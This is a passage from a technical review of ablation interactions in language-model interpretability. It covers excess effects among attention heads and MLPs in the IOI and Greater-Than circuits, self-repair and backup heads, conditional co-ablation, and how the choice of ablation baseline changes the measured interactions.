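The largest excess comes from two groups with opposing effects, the name movers and the negative name movers, rather than from redundancy. The negative name movers work against the right answer on this task, so removing them alone raised the logit difference by 2.27 under mean ablation. Removing the name movers alone lowered it by 0.30. If these effects were additive, removing both groups would raise it by 1.97, but it rose by only 0.14. Erramilli's explanation is that the negative name movers suppress names that other heads have copied, so they have much less to suppress once the name movers are gone.

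The same excess also means that ablating the name movers alone can understate their contribution. Removing them lowers the logit difference by 0.30 when the negative name movers are working and by 2.13 when they are not. An experimenter who ablates only the name movers therefore measures about a seventh of what they contribute in the absence of the heads that oppose them. Under zero ablation, Erramilli's figures imply that removing the name movers alone *raises* the logit difference by about 0.12, although these heads copy the right answer to the output.

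Erramilli divides each excess by the number of head pairs to check that group size does not explain the ranking. The top excess per pair is 6.8 times the next under mean ablation and 5.3 times under zero ablation. This is a reasonable rough check, but the exact ratios mean little because a group's excess also includes interactions among three or more heads.

Subtracting the three single effects and the three pair excesses from the joint effect of all three groups leaves a three-way residual of 0.32 under mean ablation and 0.60 under zero ablation. Both intervals exclude zero, but the residual is small next to the pair terms, which add up to about 3.4 in each case.

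### Pairs of single heads

Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured pairs of individual heads in the same circuit. They replaced a head's output with its output on a matching prompt that has three unrelated names, so no name repeats. In the part of their matrix shown below, the columns are the four S-inhibition heads. The first nine rows are the heads that detect the repeated name and pass the signal on, and the last two are the negative name movers.

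| Head | Group | Single effect | 7.3 | 7.9 | 8.6 | 8.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Duplicate-token | 0.181 | −0.012 | −0.049 | −0.050 | −0.036 |
| 0.10 | Duplicate-token | 0.172 | −0.043 | −0.051 | −0.060 | −0.027 |
| 3.0 | Duplicate-token | 0.544 | −0.064 | −0.099 | −0.167 | −0.116 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 1.082 | −0.067 | −0.240 | −0.503 | −0.203 |
| 5.8 | Induction | 0.106 | −0.046 | −0.072 | −0.087 | −0.018 |
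| 5.9 | Induction | 0.380 | −0.023 | −0.099 | −0.162 | −0.118 |
| 6.9 | Induction | 0.443 | −0.025 | −0.131 | −0.295 | −0.069 |
| 2.2 | Previous-token | 0.059 | −0.004 | −0.012 | −0.031 | −0.013 |
| 4.11 | Previous-token | 0.451 | −0.037 | −0.127 | −0.252 | −0.079 |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.249 | +0.173 | +0.366 | +0.630 | +0.447 |
| 11.10 | Negative name mover | −0.828 | +0.112 | +0.249 | +0.420 | +0.220 |

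All 36 excesses in the first nine rows are negative, and every interval excludes zero. Chance alone would make only one or two of the 36 intervals exclude zero, and would not give all the excesses the same sign. This fits Wang and colleagues' account, in which these heads supply the S-inhibition heads with the position of the repeated name, so ablating one of them does less damage when a head that uses its signal has already been ablated.

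The sizes of the excesses also fit this account. If head 5.5 affected the answer only through head 8.6, ablating it after 8.6 would have no further effect, and the excess would be −1.08, the negative of its single effect. It is actually −0.50, so 8.6 cannot be its only route. But its excesses with all four S-inhibition heads add up to −1.01, close in size to its single effect. The same holds for most of the other suppliers. For eight of the nine, the total is between 81% and 117% of the single effect in size, while head 5.8's total is about twice its single effect. This agreement is only suggestive, because adding up pair terms ignores interactions among larger groups.

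The eight excesses for the negative name movers are all positive. Ablating head 8.6 roughly halves the harm that each of these heads does, from 1.25 to 0.62 for head 10.7 and from 0.83 to 0.41 for head 11.10. Head 10.7 also depends on the name movers. Removing it from the intact model raised the logit difference by 1.25, but after Vaidvanathan and colleagues ablated all three name movers, removing it lowered the logit difference by 0.27. This excess of about 1.5 for one negative name mover agrees well with Erramilli's 1.83 for both, even though the prompts and the baseline were different.

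### Two results on the backups

The studies seem to agree less about the backups. Erramilli found a clear positive excess between the name movers and the backup group. Vaidvanathan and colleagues tested each backup head against the three name movers together and found almost no excess for heads 9.0, 10.1 and 10.10. According to Wang and colleagues, these are three of the four backups that behave like name movers, so one would expect them to show the effect most clearly.

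| Backup head | Behaves like a name mover | Excess with the three name movers |
|---|---|---|
| 9.0 | yes | +0.009 |
| 10.1 | yes | +0.017 |
| 10.6 | yes | +0.097 |
| 10.10 | yes | −0.015 |
| 9.7 | no | +0.028 |
| 10.2 | no | +0.260 |
| 11.2 | no | +0.596 |
| 11.9 | no | +0.066 |

Much of the disagreement may come from comparing a group with its members. The eight excesses in the table add up to 1.06, about the same as Erramilli's group excess. More than half of the total comes from head 11.2, which lowers the logit difference in the intact model but raises it once the name movers are ablated. The match is probably partly luck, because the group excess also includes interactions between the name movers and two or more backups at once. But the comparison shows that a backup group can have a large excess even when the members most like name movers have almost none.

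Wang and colleagues selected as backups the heads whose direct effect on the logits exceeded 2% *after* they had knocked out the name movers. A head that contributes the same amount before and after the knockout can pass this test, even though its excess is zero.

The baselines could also make a difference. Replacing a name mover's output with its average over many prompts with different names removes most of what is specific to one name. Replacing it with the output from a single other prompt makes the name mover write the wrong name at full strength. If a backup responds to whether some name has already reached the output, the average might trigger it while the wrong name might not, but neither study tested this.

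Prompts are another possible cause. Removing the name movers caused a drop of 0.46 on Erramilli's original template and an average drop of 0.30 over all eight combinations, so even the single effects vary with wording and word order. Measuring the eight backups individually on Erramilli's prompts, with both kinds of baseline, would probably settle the question.

### MLPs that compare years

The rows and columns can also be whole MLP layers. Vaidvanathan and colleagues studied the Greater-Than task, in which GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". Any two-digit ending above 32 is a sensible answer. The score is the average logit of the endings above the starting year minus the average logit of the rest. To ablate an MLP, they replaced its output with its average on prompts where the starting year ends in 01.

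Hanna, Liu and Variengien, who first described this circuit, presented the early MLPs as a chain in which each relies on those before it, except that MLP 2 does not rely on MLP 1. In a pure chain, ablating an early MLP would remove part of the input to the later ones, so every excess would be negative.

| Pair | Excess |
|---|---|
| MLP 0 and MLP 1 | −0.286 |
| MLP 0 and MLP 2 | −0.391 |
| MLP 0 and MLP 3 | −0.361 |
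| MLP 1 and MLP 3 | −0.039 |
| MLP 1 and MLP 2 | +0.216 |
| MLP 2 and MLP 3 | +0.134 |

MLP 0 behaves as the chain predicts, but MLP 2 does not. Ablating MLP 1 alone reduced performance by 0.374, and ablating MLP 2 alone reduced it by 0.517. Ablating both reduced it by 1.107, which is 24% more than the sum. Vaidvanathan and colleagues conclude that MLP 2 partly does the same work as MLP 1 and MLP 3. The signs stayed the same when they took the replacement outputs from individual prompts. The original study of the circuit did not ablate these MLPs in combination, so it could not have found this overlap.

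### Neuron pairs with small excesses

In other experiments, pairs added little beyond the individual effects. In *Perturbation Probing*, Liu, Li and Wu (2026) looked for MLP neurons that control whether a chat model refuses a harmful request. Their score is the average logit of refusing openings such as "Sorry" minus that of compliant ones such as "Sure". In each of four models, they measured all 105 pairs of the 15 highest-ranked neurons. For each pair they report an additivity ratio, |E(i,j)| / |Δ(i,j)|, the excess as a share of the joint effect.

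On Qwen3-4B the mean ratio was 0.022, so the joint effect was within about 2% of the sum. On Llama-3.1-8B it was 0.064 for neurons in the same layer and 0.259 for neurons in different layers. An excess of a quarter of the joint effect is not negligible, so the evidence that neuron effects add up comes mostly from Qwen3-4B. For the other two models the ratio was between 0.74 and 1.48, but Liu and colleagues consider these ratios noise because the single effects were so small.

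They argue that additivity within a layer is exact, because neurons in the same layer do not feed into each other. This is true of the layer's output, but the score also depends on later layers, which can respond non-linearly to the combined change. Many of the same-layer pairs in Llama-3.1-8B came from its last layer, where only the final rescaling follows, so the low ratio there may not hold for earlier layers.

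The Qwen3-4B figure also leaves out pairs in which neither neuron had an effect above 0.5. This avoids dividing by noise, but it favours low ratios. Suppose one neuron has an effect of 0.60 and another has an effect of 0.03 that depends entirely on the first. Ablating both has an effect of 0.60, so the ratio is only 0.05 even though the dependence is complete.

Ratios are also hard to compare across experiments, as the results above show. The last column divides by the sum of the sizes of the two single effects instead.

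| Pair | Excess | Joint effect | Excess / joint effect | Excess / single effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B in the three-head example | +1 | 1 | 1.00 | undefined |
| Name movers and backups, original template | +1.06 | 1.87 | 0.56 | 1.30 |
| Name movers and negative name movers | +1.83 | −0.14 | 13.5 | 0.71 |
| MLP 1 and MLP 2 in Greater-Than | +0.22 | 1.11 | 0.20 | 0.24 |

Dividing the interaction by the joint effect can give a meaningless ratio, such as 13.5, when two effects nearly cancel. Dividing it by the single effects instead fails for perfect duplicates, because their single effects are zero. A study should therefore report the single and joint effects as well as the ratio.

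Liu and colleagues also added up the pair interactions on each of 16 prompts and checked whether the total correlated with what the single-neuron effects had missed. The correlations were 0.20 for Llama-3.2-3B and 0.18 for Qwen3-4B, and they conclude that the interactions are noise without a consistent direction. This is weak evidence, because with only 16 prompts, a measured correlation of 0.2 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.6.

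Two neurons in Qwen3.5-2B show the opposite pattern in the same paper. Both help the model correct users who state something false. Ablating one changed the model's answer on one of 16 prompts and ablating the other changed two, while ablating both changed five. Liu and colleagues call the circuit cooperative. As with accuracy, however, counting changed answers can produce this result even when the effects on the logits add exactly.

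### Attention heads and sycophancy

Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, studied sycophancy, the tendency of chat models to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. They prompted Google's Gemma-2-9B-it to play people who agree for different reasons, such as warmth, flattery or fear of conflict, and then ablated 96 attention heads across six layers. Of these, 26 mattered more for agreement out of warmth than for the other two kinds.

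Among these specialised heads, ablating 22.3 and 22.9 together disrupted the output substantially more than ablating either alone, which Jain and colleagues call synergy. For other pairs, ablating both heads did little more damage than ablating one, which they call redundancy. But two heads with additive effects also do more damage together than either does alone, so showing an interaction requires comparing the joint effect with the sum of the individual effects. When ablating a second head adds little damage, the joint effect minus that sum is zero or negative, whereas redundancy is positive under the convention used here. Such heads may instead work in series, or the second head may not matter.

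Their score creates a further difficulty. Jain and colleagues measure damage with the KL divergence, which compares the model's probabilities for the next token before and after ablation. For small changes, it is roughly half the variance of the change in the logits, weighted by the model's probabilities. If two ablations change the logits by a and b, and these changes add exactly, then

KL(a + b) ≈ KL(a) + KL(b) + Cov(a, b)

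The last term is positive when the two ablations shift the logits in similar directions. Two identical changes together give four times the divergence of one, which is twice the sum of their separate divergences. An excess in KL divergence can therefore appear without any interaction in the logits, and this might explain the synergy between 22.3 and 22.9. Both heads are in layer 22, so neither receives the other's output, and any real interaction between them must arise later, such as in the MLP of the same layer, later layers or the final conversion to probabilities.

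### Predicting unseen ablations

A significant excess shows that two components interact, but it does not show that pair terms are worth adding to a general account of the network. Suppose we predict the effect of removing any set U from the matrix:

Δ(U) ≈ Σ Δ(i) + Σ E(i,j)

where the sums run over the components and pairs in U. This formula reproduces every single and every pair ablation exactly, whatever the network does, because those are the runs that define its terms. Its fit to them is no evidence in its favour. Only larger sets that played no part in the fitting can test it.

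Adding pair terms to single effects can badly mispredict the effect of removing three components. In the three-head example, it predicts an effect of 2 for removing all three heads, because it adds the excess of +1 for A and B to single effects that already sum to the true effect of 1. For the three groups that Erramilli studied, however, pair terms reduce the error from more than 3 logits to about 0.3 when predicting the effect of removing all three groups under mean ablation.

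Removing whole groups is an extreme case, so Erramilli also tested predictions on 239 ablations of varying combinations of the 13 heads, using one template and mean ablation. The test used five-fold cross-validation, in which each model is fitted to four fifths of the ablations and predicts the remaining fifth, in rotation. The simplest model uses only the number of heads missing from each group, but it allows for nonlinear effects within a group. For example, removing four backups can have more than twice the effect of removing two. More complex models add pair terms, each of which is the product of the fractions of heads missing from two groups.

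| Model | Average error (logits) | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Separate group effects only | 0.386 | 0.752 |
| Adding backups × negative name movers | 0.386 | 0.754 |
| Adding name movers × backups | 0.377 | 0.774 |
| Adding name movers × negative name movers | 0.259 | 0.887 |
| Adding all three products | 0.236 | 0.907 |

R² is the share of the variation in the results that the model predicts. A model with a separate effect for each head reached an R² of at most 0.759, so the missing information was in the combinations of heads. Adding the product term for name movers and negative name movers cut the average error by a third, and it helped in all 200 data splits that Erramilli checked.

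The product term for name movers and backups reduced the error by only about 2%, even though removing both groups completely produces an excess of more than 1. Erramilli points out that an interaction can be strong when whole groups are missing but contribute little to predictions if few of the tested ablations come close to that state. The term may also have helped little because a product grows in proportion to the number of missing heads, whereas backups may matter only once nearly all the name movers are gone. Whether a pair term is necessary therefore depends on which ablations someone wants to predict.

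Held-out ablations also help identify the right pair. If an experimenter always removes two components together, the data cannot show which one is responsible. Erramilli demonstrated this with an artificial system of 64 components, only a few of which had any effect. In the data used for fitting, one irrelevant component followed the same on-off pattern as a relevant one, so both explained the results equally well. New ablations that varied the two independently showed which one was irrelevant. Models without pair terms stayed below R² = 0.5 on new ablations of this system, however well Erramilli calibrated them, because two of its four built-in effects were interactions.

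The same test can show that pair terms are unnecessary. Erramilli measured how strongly the chat model Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct leaned towards refusing a request by comparing the log-probability of four refusing openings with that of four compliant ones. The interventions pushed the residual stream along a fixed direction at each of eight layers, in various combinations and at different strengths. On 128 new combinations and 224 new prompts, at a strength not used for fitting, an additive model with 20 parameters reached R² = 0.983. Adding a product term for each of the 28 pairs of layers left R² at 0.983 or 0.984 and made the average error 0.3% worse. The interval for the change runs from 3.6% worse to 5.7% better, so a modest benefit remains possible.

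This result is limited evidence about ablation, because adding a direction to the stream is different from removing a component. The reported errors also suggest that the pushes were small, since the responses had a standard deviation of only about 0.04. For the related case of a single component and the routes around it, Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that the interaction is limited by the product of the sizes of the two changes and by how sharply the rest of the network curves between the two states. Halving both changes can therefore cut an interaction to about a quarter. Removing whole heads from the same model is a much larger change and could still produce large excesses.

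## Backup components and interactions beyond pairs

A pairwise matrix can miss redundancy entirely. Suppose a network has three interchangeable heads, X, Y and Z, and scores 1 if at least one of them works and 0 otherwise.

| Heads ablated | Effect Δ | Sum of single effects | Sum of single effects and pair excesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| any one | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| any two | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| all three | 1 | 0 | 0 |

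Removing one or two of the three heads has no effect because any remaining head is enough to produce the behaviour, so every single-head effect and every pair excess is 0. The matrix would look the same if the three heads did nothing, yet removing all three destroys the behaviour. In the expansion from the intact model, only the term for all three heads is nonzero.

The redundancy becomes measurable when some of the components have already been ablated. With X ablated, the excess of Y and Z is +1. With both X and Y ablated, ablating Z alone has an effect of 1. However, it is hard to know which components to ablate first.

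### Self-repair

In real language models, ablating one component often changes what later components do. Self-repair occurs when those later components make up for the loss within the same forward pass. Wang and colleagues found an early example in the backup name movers of the IOI circuit. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues reported similar compensation after ablating whole layers of a language model and called it the Hydra effect.

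Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for self-repair on ordinary text by ablating one head at a time. They compared the change in the correct token's logit with the head's direct effect, which is the amount the head's own output adds to that logit. If a head adds 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, later parts of the network have repaired 0.3. Many heads in the later layers of several model families showed some repair. It was rarely complete, and it varied so much between tokens that ablating a head sometimes improved the prediction.

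Some of this repair comes from LayerNorm, the rescaling step before the logits. LayerNorm divides the residual stream by a factor S that is proportional to the stream's length. Ablating a head usually shortens the stream, so the factor falls to some smaller S′ and everything that remains gets larger:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

If the original logit is 15 and S/S′ is 1.02, the first term alone restores 0.3. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that rescaling offsets 30% of a head's direct effect on average.

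Another cause is that some later neurons partly cancel what an earlier head writes. Suppose a head adds 1 to the right logit and a later neuron subtracts 0.7 in response. Ablating the head then lowers the logit by only 0.3, because the neuron no longer subtracts its 0.7. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure. They found that a few neurons in the last MLP often accounted for much of the repair, though not the same neurons on every prompt.

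The ablation excess does not distinguish a cancelling neuron from a true backup. Suppose the network has a backup head instead of the neuron, and this head adds nothing to the logit while the first head works but adds 0.7 once the first head is ablated. Ablating the first head again lowers the logit by 0.3, and the excess of the pair is +0.7 in both cases. Of the single effects, only the second component's differs, since ablating the neuron alone raises the logit by 0.7 and ablating the backup alone leaves it unchanged.

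The IOI circuit has both kinds of repair. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the circuit's self-repair to the two negative name movers, which suppress names less when the name movers are missing. It finds that the backups work by a different mechanism. Measurements by Gong and colleagues support this division. The three name movers directly contributed 2.52 to the logit difference, but removing them lowered it only from 2.57 to 2.29. After the removal, the direct contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68, and that of the other 133 heads, which include the negative name movers, rose from −0.77 to +0.39. About half of the recovery therefore came from heads outside the backup group.

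### Whether backups switch on

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the word "backup" is misleading because nothing switches on. They asked four chat models whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons per model that carried more than half of the preference for the right answer. They moved these core neurons' activations in steps from their normal values to their values on a matching statement with the opposite answer, instead of deleting the neurons.

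Ahmad and colleagues found that contributions changed roughly in a straight line as the core signal changed. A component that switches on should instead contribute a constant amount until the signal falls below some level, and then contribute more. Of the 81 later units that the core could reach, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those worked against the core. One neuron in Gemma-2-9B-it lowered the score for the right answer by 2.1 in the normal model but raised it by up to 3.9 when the researchers changed the core signal far enough. On this account, the connection between the core and the neuron is always active, and an ablation only reveals it.

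The main evidence comes from a single task and from units that the researchers selected because they promote or suppress words about truth. But the researchers report the same pattern for seven of the ten IOI heads that their intervention could reach. Data from Gong and colleagues also fit this pattern. They weakened the name movers in four equal steps and measured the average damage from ablating one backup. The damage rose almost linearly, from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104. But these are averages over heads and prompts, so they could hide thresholds in individual cases.

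Ahmad and colleagues also found that rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the response they checked. This does not necessarily conflict with the 30% estimate, because removing a head reduces the norm of the residual stream, while swapping a signal for its opposite may not.

### Conditional co-ablation

Whatever the mechanism, a researcher may want to know which components start to matter once a particular group is gone. The method that Gong and colleagues propose, conditional co-ablation, has four steps:

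1. Choose a group G, such as the three name movers.
2. Ablate each candidate component u in the otherwise intact model and measure its effect.
3. Ablate G, then ablate each candidate as well and measure its additional effect.
4. Rank the candidates by how much their effect has grown.

The change in a candidate's effect has a simple relation to the interaction terms. The effect of u after the removal of G is

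Δ(u|G) = v(N\G) − v(N\(G∪u)) = Δ(G∪u) − Δ(G)

Let I(T) be the term for group T in the expansion from the intact model, so that I(u) = Δ(u) and I(ij) = E(i,j). Then Δ(G∪u) is the sum of I(T) over every non-empty group inside G∪u, and Δ(G) is the sum over every non-empty group inside G. Subtracting the second sum from the first cancels every group that does not contain u. Moving Δ(u) to the left-hand side gives

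Δ(u|G) − Δ(u) = Σ over non-empty R⊆G of I(R∪u)

The change in effect is therefore the sum of the interactions of every order that link u to members of G. If G contains three name movers, the sum has seven terms: three pairs, three triples and one group of four. For the three interchangeable heads, with G = {X, Y} and u = Z, the two pair terms are 0 and the triple term is 1, so the change is 1.

Measuring this sum takes two runs per candidate, plus one run of the intact model and one with G ablated. For the 141 heads of GPT-2 small outside G, the total is 284 runs per prompt. Measuring the seven interactions separately would take 1,136 runs, because every subset of G needs its own runs, and the number doubles with each component added to G. But the sum does not identify which members of G are responsible, and positive and negative interactions can cancel.

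Gong and colleagues rank candidates by a quantity related to the sum. They record the change in every logit and define the size of an effect as the variance of these changes, weighted by the intact model's probabilities. A candidate's score is the size of its effect with G removed minus the size with G present. For a component with no effect in the intact model, the score is the weighted variance of the summed interactions.

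The score squares each effect's size, so it ignores the effect's direction. A cancelling neuron that has nothing left to cancel gets a negative score, which is useful in a search for backups. But a component whose effect changes sign can also get a negative score. In measurements by Vaidyanathan and colleagues, the effect of backup head 11.2 went from −0.36 to +0.24 when the name movers were ablated, the largest change of any backup. If the score used only the logit difference, this head would score 0.24² − 0.36², or about −0.07.

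### Why the intact model may not be enough

Gong and colleagues also prove that some backups cannot be detected by any score that uses only three measurements of a component in the intact model: its activation, its single-ablation effect and the derivative of the output with respect to its activation.

Their proof uses a small artificial network. Let q be 1 when the main group is working and 0 when it is not, and let b be the activation of a backup, normally 1. The output is

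q + (1 − q) × b

A third component, n, also has an activation of 1 but never affects the output. While q is 1, the activation of the backup, b, is multiplied by zero, so ablating either b or n changes nothing, and the derivative is zero for both. Any score based only on these activations, ablation effects and derivatives must therefore rank b and n equally. Once q is 0, ablating b reduces the output from 1 to 0, while ablating n still has no effect.

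The proof shows that these scores can fail, but they may not always do so, because real backups usually have some effect in the intact model. The proof also does not cover measurements that compare components with one another.

### Recovering the IOI backups

The IOI circuit is a natural test because the effects of ablating its name movers and backups are far from additive. Gong and colleagues found that ablating the three name movers lowered the logit difference by 0.28, and ablating the eight backups lowered it by 0.30. Ablating all eleven heads lowered it by 1.30, although the effects of ablating each head alone add up to only 0.67. The effects for a random set of the same size were roughly additive. Within each of the two groups, the joint effect was slightly below the sum of the single effects, so all of the positive excess comes from interactions between the groups.

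Gong and colleagues then gave the method the three name movers and checked whether it ranked the eight documented backups above the other 133 heads. They report the ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen head from the other 133. A random ranking would score 0.5.

| Score used for ranking | State of the model | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Single-ablation effect, zero baseline | intact | 0.603 |
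| Best gradient-based score | intact | 0.665 |
| Single-ablation effect, mean baseline | intact | 0.753 |
| Co-activation with the name movers | intact | 0.93 |
| Ablation effect without the name movers | damaged | 0.758 |
| Growth predicted from pair interactions alone | both | 0.927 |
| Change in the gradient-based score | both | 0.938 |
| Conditional co-ablation, zero baseline | both | 0.941 |
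| Conditional co-ablation, mean baseline | both | 0.974 |

The paper's headline comparison is 0.941 against 0.665 for the best attribution score from the intact model. This understates how much can be learned without ablation. Co-activation, which measures how closely the size of a head's output tracks that of the name movers, reaches 0.93 on the intact model. The proof does not rule this out, because co-activation compares two components. Pair interactions alone reach 0.927, so higher-order interactions add little on this circuit, unlike in the example with three interchangeable heads.

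Despite the high ROC-AUC, only four of the top eight heads were documented backups, and about six of the top 20. The other four in the top eight may be false positives, or backups that the original study did not label because its list depended on a cut-off. To reduce this dependence, Gong and colleagues built a second list of five likely backups using only the heads' behaviour in the intact model. On that list, conditional co-ablation had a ROC-AUC of 0.983, compared with 0.444 for single ablation.

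Two controls support the main result. All eight documented backups are in the last three layers, so a method could do well just by preferring late heads. Among heads in those layers, conditional co-ablation still reached an ROC-AUC of 0.909, compared with 0.691 for single ablation. Gong and colleagues also searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task and overall change in the output. When they ablated these sets instead of the name movers, the average ROC-AUC fell to about 0.40. The ranking therefore depends on which heads are missing, not just on how badly the model is damaged.

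Rescaling does not explain the result either. With the LayerNorm factors fixed at their values in the intact model, the backups kept about 80% of their growth and the ROC-AUC rose to 0.983.

Gong and colleagues also tested whether the selected heads take part in the repair. After ablating the name movers, they froze the top eight heads at their intact outputs so that these heads could not respond to the ablation. This lowered the logit difference by a further 0.90, compared with 0.57 for the documented backups and 0.27 for random heads. But freezing the eight heads ranked highest by the gradient-based score lowered it by 1.36, and none of those heads was a documented backup. A large loss in this test therefore shows that the heads' responses matter to the task, but it does not show that the heads are backups.

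### Other tasks and models

The evidence beyond this circuit is weaker. Gong and colleagues tested four other groups of heads in GPT-2 small, using three kinds of prompt for each, and measured how much each remaining head contributed to the repair by freezing the heads individually. The method's scores correlated positively with this measure in 11 of the 12 cases, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12 (interval 0.05 to 0.20).

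They also studied eight other models, from Pythia-160M to Llama-3.1-8B. No one has documented backups in these models, so they removed the four strongest induction heads along with ten more heads chosen by each method, and measured the damage to the model's predictions on repeated sequences. Heads chosen by conditional co-ablation did 1.9 to 22 times as much damage as random ones. But any method that finds important heads does well on this test, whether or not those heads are backups. Conditional co-ablation did best on four of the eight models, though only by tiny margins on two of them. A gradient-based score from the intact model did about as well on average (6.9 times the random damage, compared with 6.7).

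The main practical limit is that someone has to supply the first group. On IOI the group need not be complete, since a single name mover was enough for a ROC-AUC of 0.94. Adding irrelevant heads to the three name movers reduced the ROC-AUC to 0.92 with one and 0.74 with four. In other networks, an incomplete group may not be enough. With three interchangeable heads, X, Y and Z, supplying only X would reveal nothing, because Y and Z would still compensate for each other.

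### The circuit and the rest of the model

The same before-and-after comparison works for whole groups of candidates. The excess of −2.52 between the 26 heads of the IOI circuit and the other 118 is an extreme case, because it sums interactions over about 2 × 10^43 sets of heads. Because of this excess, ablating all 144 heads has a smaller effect (3.68) than ablating the circuit alone (4.75). Vaidyanathan and colleagues saw this on 860 of 1,000 prompts, and they note that Shi and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern when they removed connections between components instead of heads.

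The baseline for each head is its output on a prompt with three unrelated names. Only heads move information between positions, so replacing all of their outputs makes the last position identical to the last position in that prompt. Neither of the original names appears in that prompt, so the logit difference between them should average close to zero. The loss of 3.68 is therefore roughly the model's entire score.

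Ablating only the circuit lowers the logit difference to about −1.1, so the model gives the wrong name a higher logit than the correct one. A likely reason is that the other 118 heads still process the original prompt, in which the wrong name occurs twice, and the circuit no longer counteracts them.

Serial dependence alone could not produce an excess this large. If the 118 heads only depended on the circuit, their effect would fall from 1.44 to 0 without it, for an excess of −1.44. The remaining −1.08 is the harm they do once the circuit is gone. Because of this reversal, the effects also cannot be treated as shares of a total. Dividing 4.75 by 3.68 would credit the circuit with 129% of what all the heads contribute.

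## What replaces a removed component, and how the score is measured

Every measurement so far depends on the value that replaces an ablated component and the score that compares the runs. Together with the prompts, these two choices define the value function v, and every dividend, Shapley value, interaction index and ablation excess is calculated from v. Changing either choice can change the size of an interaction, and sometimes its sign, even though the network's weights stay the same.

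### Six ways to ablate a component

Zero ablation sets the component's output to zero. This deletes everything the component writes, including any part that is the same on every prompt, which later layers may rely on. It suits studies of what happens when the component is cut out of the model, as in pruning.

Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average over a set of reference prompts. Later layers lose only the part of the output that varies between prompts, so the result measures how much the model needs the component's information about this particular prompt. Averaging over prompts with the same template preserves whatever the template determines, which averaging over ordinary text does not. The average may also be a value that the component never produces.

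Resample ablation replaces the component's output with its output on another, randomly chosen prompt, and averages the score over many draws. Later layers receive a realistic value, but it carries information about the wrong prompt.

Counterfactual ablation pairs each prompt with a similar one that differs in a chosen respect, such as the names, and replaces the component's value with its value on the second prompt. This measures how much of the difference between the prompts passes through the component. If a component writes the same large value on both prompts, counterfactual ablation has no effect, while zero ablation may have a large one. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* formalizes this in a simplified model, where swapping in another prompt's value measures a component's contrast between prompts, deleting the value measures its absolute level, and neither measurement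 limits the other. Counterfactual mean ablation instead averages over the counterfactual prompts, as Wang and colleagues did for the IOI circuit.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, propose a sixth method, optimal ablation, which replaces a component's output with the constant that harms task performance least. This measures how well the model could do if the component carried no information about the prompt. The constant has no formula, so they start from the average output and improve it by gradient descent. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, trains one constant per component for up to 1,000 steps and then reuses it.

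### How the baseline creates or erases an interaction

Suppose two heads, A and B, each write 1 towards the right answer on one prompt, and the score is the sum of what they write, clipped to between 0 and 1. Both heads write 1 on half of the other prompts and 0 on the rest. On the counterfactual prompt, each head writes −1, which favours the wrong answer.

| Baseline | Δ(A) and Δ(B) | Δ(A,B) | Excess E(A,B) | Shapley value of each head |
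|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 1 | +1 | 0.5 |
| Mean (0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Resample, same other prompt for both heads | 0 | 0.5 | +0.5 | 0.25 |
| Resample, a separate prompt for each head | 0 | 0.25 | +0.25 | 0.125 |
| Counterfactual (−1) | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.5 |

With a zero baseline, the heads look perfectly redundant. With the mean, they do not interact, because two half-strength outputs are still enough for a full score. With the counterfactual, the replaced head's wrong output cancels the other head's correct output, so removing the second head lowers the score no further, and the excess has the sign of serial dependence. The Shapley values are the same in the first and last rows, although the excesses are opposite.

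All of these rows are valid. Each baseline defines a different v, so every index depends on the choice of baseline. Only the intact score v(N) is the same for every baseline, so even an expansion that starts from the intact model depends on the baseline in every other state.

When two components multiply, as in the output w × (p − 2) × (q − 3), their interaction is w × (p − p₀) × (q − q₀), where p₀ and q₀ are the baselines that replace p and q. The interaction is zero if either component's actual value equals its baseline. Mean ablation therefore shows no interaction on a prompt where one component is at its average, and counterfactual ablation shows none if one component has the same value on both prompts.

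In *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values*, Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2021) work through this function with p = 3 and q = 4, where the output is w. Baselines of 2 and 3 give a single dividend of w, for the pair, and Shapley values of w/2 each. Baselines of 1 and 1 give four terms: 2w for the empty set, −4w for p, −3w for q and 6w for the pair, so the Shapley values become −w for p and 0 for q. They prove that m wrong baselines can turn one interaction of this kind into as many as 2^m terms.

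"Wrong" here assumes that the shortest list of terms is the true one. That is reasonable for a function written as a single product but less obvious for a trained network. Ren and colleagues also tested image classifiers, with pixels or patches as the players, using a ratio that rises when interactions survive masking or new ones appear. On handwritten digits, the ratio was 1.17 for zero baselines and 0.30 for mean baselines. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, it was 0.66 for zero and 0.80 for the mean, so neither baseline was better on both datasets. Their trained baselines had the lowest ratios, as expected, since the training favours simple explanations.

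The choice of baseline sometimes makes little difference. Erramilli's ranking of the IOI group excesses was the same under zero and mean ablation. The excesses of the early MLPs in the Greater-Than task also kept their signs when Vaidyanathan and colleagues changed the baseline, although the excess for MLP 2 and MLP 3 fell from 0.134 with average outputs to 0.087 with outputs from individual prompts. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the five heads in Llama-3.1-8B that it had identified as most important for GSM8K maths problems. Performance fell by 40.6% under zero ablation and 36.3% under mean ablation. However, these figures are joint effects, and two baselines can give similar joint effects but different single effects, and therefore different excesses.

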